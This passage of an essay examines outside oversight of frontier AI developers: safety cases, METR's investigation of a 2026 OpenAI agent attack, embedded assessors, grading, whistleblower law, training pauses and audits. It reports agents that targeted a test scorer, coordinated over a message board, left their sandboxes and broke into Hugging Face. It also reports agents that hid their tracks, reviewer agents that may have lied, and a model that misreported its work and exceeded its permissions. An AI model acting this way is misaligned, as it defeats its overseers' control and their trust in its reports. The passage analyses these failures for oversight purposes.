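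Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate its total risk, including the chance that it failed to think of a danger, that its tests missed one, or that its safeguards will not work. Ord and colleagues similarly advise allowing for a mistake in the argument behind an estimate. Collman and colleagues praise NASA for publishing such estimates, but these can still be overconfident, as when NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. Feynman was able to criticize that figure because the managers had stated it, so I think companies should publish their estimates even if the first ones are poor. Collman and colleagues would probably reject any low figure, since they think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence.

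A company can also rewrite its own framework. Of the five companies, only Anthropic had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it later removed that promise. In February 2026 it also weakened its pledge to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This supports the view that the companies continue development more because of competition than because of misplaced confidence.

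Late in 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds, which would reduce the disadvantage of being careful. Before its models passed each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code.

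### Safety cases and the Nimrod

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs have long asked for such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which scores on practice tasks shape a model's behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes models behave in ways that are hard to predict.

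The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out how the company would check the argument:

- A member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If staff discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness, they start a plan for pausing every run it affects.
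- Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is true.

The veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, since whether the run goes ahead depends on the most cautious reviewer instead of the most optimistic one. The dissent report is a weaker check because its author is assigned to criticize, and experiments suggest that groups learn more from people who really disagree. The author also works for the same company and may share the training team's assumptions.

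The pause rule might have prevented the July attack. A safety case for OpenAI's tests would have had to include the claim that the sandbox kept agents apart, but staff learned on 27 June that agents were using a message board. However, The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, so it is unclear whether they would have applied to an evaluation such as ExploitGym. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

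A company can write a safety case without learning anything from it. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the aircraft, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

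That safety case missed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the inquiry concluded that careful work would have found the hazard and prevented the loss. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. QinetiQ did not correct them. The inquiry found that QinetiQ had supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.

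Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, explained in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that when a company asks engineers to argue that a system is safe, they tend to look for evidence that it is and to read doubtful evidence in its favour. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe. Haddon-Cave made a similar point by recommending that safety cases be renamed "Risk Cases". His *Zen and safety cases* (2017) later listed other faults in the military's safety cases, including obscure language, excessive length and too little input from the people who operated the equipment.

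An AI developer is under more pressure than the Nimrod team was, because it usually wants to start the training run soon. But it doesn't have the team's excuse for assuming that its system is safe, since no frontier model has operated safely for 30 years.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the July attack shows how much outsiders can learn even under restrictive terms. OpenAI chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. The terms excluded how training had produced the behaviour, as well as the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. METR took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators could state whether they thought the cuts had removed anything important.

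OpenAI first offered the three investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They began with about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 records, chosen by whether the agent had used the message board. To check for gaps, they picked 100 random messages and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Their understanding changed substantially on each return visit, so a report after two days would have been much worse.

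The investigators found that most of the agents were after the scorer, so hiding the test's answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

The investigators used AI agents to do much of their reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that some of these reviewers had lied. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, complaining that the agents' work was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

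Critics have compared these terms unfavourably with air-accident investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has legal power to obtain evidence and decides for itself what to examine, although manufacturers help it with technical questions. It examined Uber's management after the crash in Tempe, whereas METR's terms kept METR from examining the decisions of OpenAI staff who had seen warnings, the part of the July attack where OpenAI's judgement mattered most. However, the NTSB's report on Tempe took about 20 months, while METR published its findings six weeks after the attack, soon enough for other developers to use them before their next round of tests.

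METR had warned about this kind of danger before the attack. In May 2026 it published a report, with help from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, on 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. Some had escaped from sandboxes or tried to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI therefore had METR's warning as well as its own staff's observations, and it continued testing.

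### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have also tested one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. An exchange like this can catch a weakness that one company's tests miss, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that both companies make. A year later, both had let agents reach real systems, and neither could have discovered this by testing the other's released models because the fault was in the test environments.

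Embedded evaluators, who work in a developer's offices for weeks or months, could check its judgement. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study AI models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to freely |
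| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models act as intended | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

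Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months, a total of about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 for the METR investigation. Apollo can also explain publicly how the restrictions affected its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. A similar review in 2025 might have revealed that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

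In September, Altman had promised access like an employee's, and these terms fall well short of that. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantial conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews with employees are important because "They help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that there are no agreed standards yet for this kind of work.

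In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. I think this is the most serious gap. In June, OpenAI's staff found the message board and let the test continue. An evaluator would not have learned about that decision by studying only the models, but might have by reading the staff's messages.

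How much confidence the public should place in an outside evaluation depends on how far the evaluators had to trust the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the organisation as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best existing practice reached only the first level, and that nobody yet knew how to carry out the third or fourth. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have experience of auditing but also a stake in there being more of it.

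Outside groups also grade the companies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about AI risk, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. In 2026, Guidelight AI Standards gave no company more than a C+ for its safety practices. Its founder, a former OpenAI safety employee, reports this in a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next, but doesn't explain how Guidelight calculated the grades.

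Grades like these can show that a company has no published plan for a danger, but they are poor evidence about anything a company keeps private, such as a sandbox that fails to contain a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ranked in the top three in 2025, and the next year all three companies' models broke into other organisations' systems. The grades may still have been right, since these companies also had some of the most capable models and disclosed their incidents. But nobody has shown that a better grade predicts fewer accidents.

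### Employees who object

Employees often know about a problem long before outside evaluators do. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone in the company with the power to investigate it. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law does not list outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports, so staff who talk to them have less protection.

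In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the METR investigation. According to Zvi, OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. In an earlier post, Zvi wrote that OpenAI felt forced to fire them. OpenAI may have had good grounds, because a company needs to control who receives dangerous or secret material, but there is too little public evidence to tell.

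Whoever was right, employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders will probably tell an evaluator less. All three have since criticised the terms for the embedded assessors. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more, and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

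Companies can also learn from incidents without waiting for someone to complain. METR wants developers to log every case of serious misbehaviour by an agent and to investigate the root causes of the worst ones, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. An investigator might retrain a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while developers release new models every few months, so some findings will concern a model the company has already replaced.

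OpenAI's September guidelines adopt much of this. They call for root-cause experiments, records that nobody can alter, and public reports once an investigation ends. These rules would help only with incidents the company admits to. The Guidelight founder writes that OpenAI failed to disclose another incident even when 31 members of Congress asked, and that it allegedly pressed employees to limit the investigation. OpenAI disputes the allegation about its employees.

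### Warnings that stopped work

OpenAI stopped or withheld work at least four times in 2026, which is fairly good evidence that a warning there can now have consequences.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Employees' access to a model for very long tasks | Failures in internal use that its tests had missed |
| August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level |
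| September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent that reached a public chatbot during training |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception than its predecessor in tests, and a habit of exceeding its permissions |

The first case is encouraging because no outside victim forced OpenAI to act. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored limited access. OpenAI published this account on the day it discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. One team had responded well to a problem it noticed, while others had allowed a worse one to continue.

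OpenAI's August pause led to a rule that leaves less to individual judgement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive an alert about a likely serious breach should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as SUBSAFE does. The monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

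California alleges that in September the training run continued for two more hours after a reviewer began looking at the alert. If so, either the rule did not cover that alert or the reviewers took four times as long as they should have. The newer guidelines would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged an alert in time, but a reviewer had started on this one promptly, so the run would not have been paused. To help in such a case, an automatic pause would have to last until somebody showed that the run was safe.

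Safety was probably not the only reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Altman called the decision a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work, so a company that cared only about sales might also have held it back. The September training pause is better evidence that OpenAI would accept a loss for safety. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause, and that it didn't know whether they were applying comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but says this had nothing to do with any incident.

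### Does safety culture transfer to AI?

David Manheim, a researcher who has written about safety culture in AI, doubts that developers can simply copy the habits of airlines and nuclear plants. Safety culture usually depends on agreement about the risks, but AI researchers disagree about them. People also take more care when they see failures often or might be hurt themselves, while the worst dangers from AI are rare, lie in the future and mostly threaten others. Checklists and drills maintain safety culture in other industries, but they suit known, present dangers. AI developers have also inherited habits from universities, where few researchers think about the risks of their work, and from start-ups, where speed comes first.

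The incidents of 2026 weaken some of these reasons. Developers now have many small failures to learn from, and a rule such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit is a routine that staff can practise. Developers also agree more than they did. In July, over 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for an option to manage the pace of frontier development worldwide. The AI industry also differs less from other industries than Manheim suggests. TEPCO's executives did not live beside their reactors, and Boeing put off safety work to protect its sales.

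His point about routines still holds for dangers that nobody has seen. A drill for a leaking sandbox will not prepare staff for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm. Manheim recommends preparing for such dangers with formal risk analysis, deliberate attacks on a company's own systems, and audits. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems. Manheim warns that audits achieve little at a company that doesn't care about safety, because it will treat them as a formality, though they can at least expose its neglect to the public.

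### What the law requires

Until recently, a developer could decline any of these outside checks, but that is beginning to change. Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. California's transparency law already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

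The national government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that signatories agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls, and that OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as part of how it keeps this promise. Because the accord doesn't define how much access an assessor needs, OpenAI can plausibly claim to honour it while giving less access than Altman promised. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could define that access, but it would be made up of the companies that have to grant it.

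A legal duty can prevent a company from cancelling an audit, but it doesn't make the auditor independent. The FAA, for example, had legal authority over Boeing but still relied on Boeing's employees. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited, and that a separate body audit the auditors. They also want standard terms so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient firm.

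Annual audits may also be too infrequent. OpenAI's staff first saw agents misusing the internet around 26 May 2026, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began 46 days later, on 11 July. An auditor who visited on a random day that year would have had about a one in eight chance of arriving between those dates. An auditor who arrived later could only have explained the attack after it had happened. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic audits with continuous monitoring and with extra reviews after a serious incident or a new release. At OpenAI, the discovery of the message board on 27 June would have triggered an extra review only if it had counted as a serious incident, and the employees who decided that the test could continue did not treat it as one.
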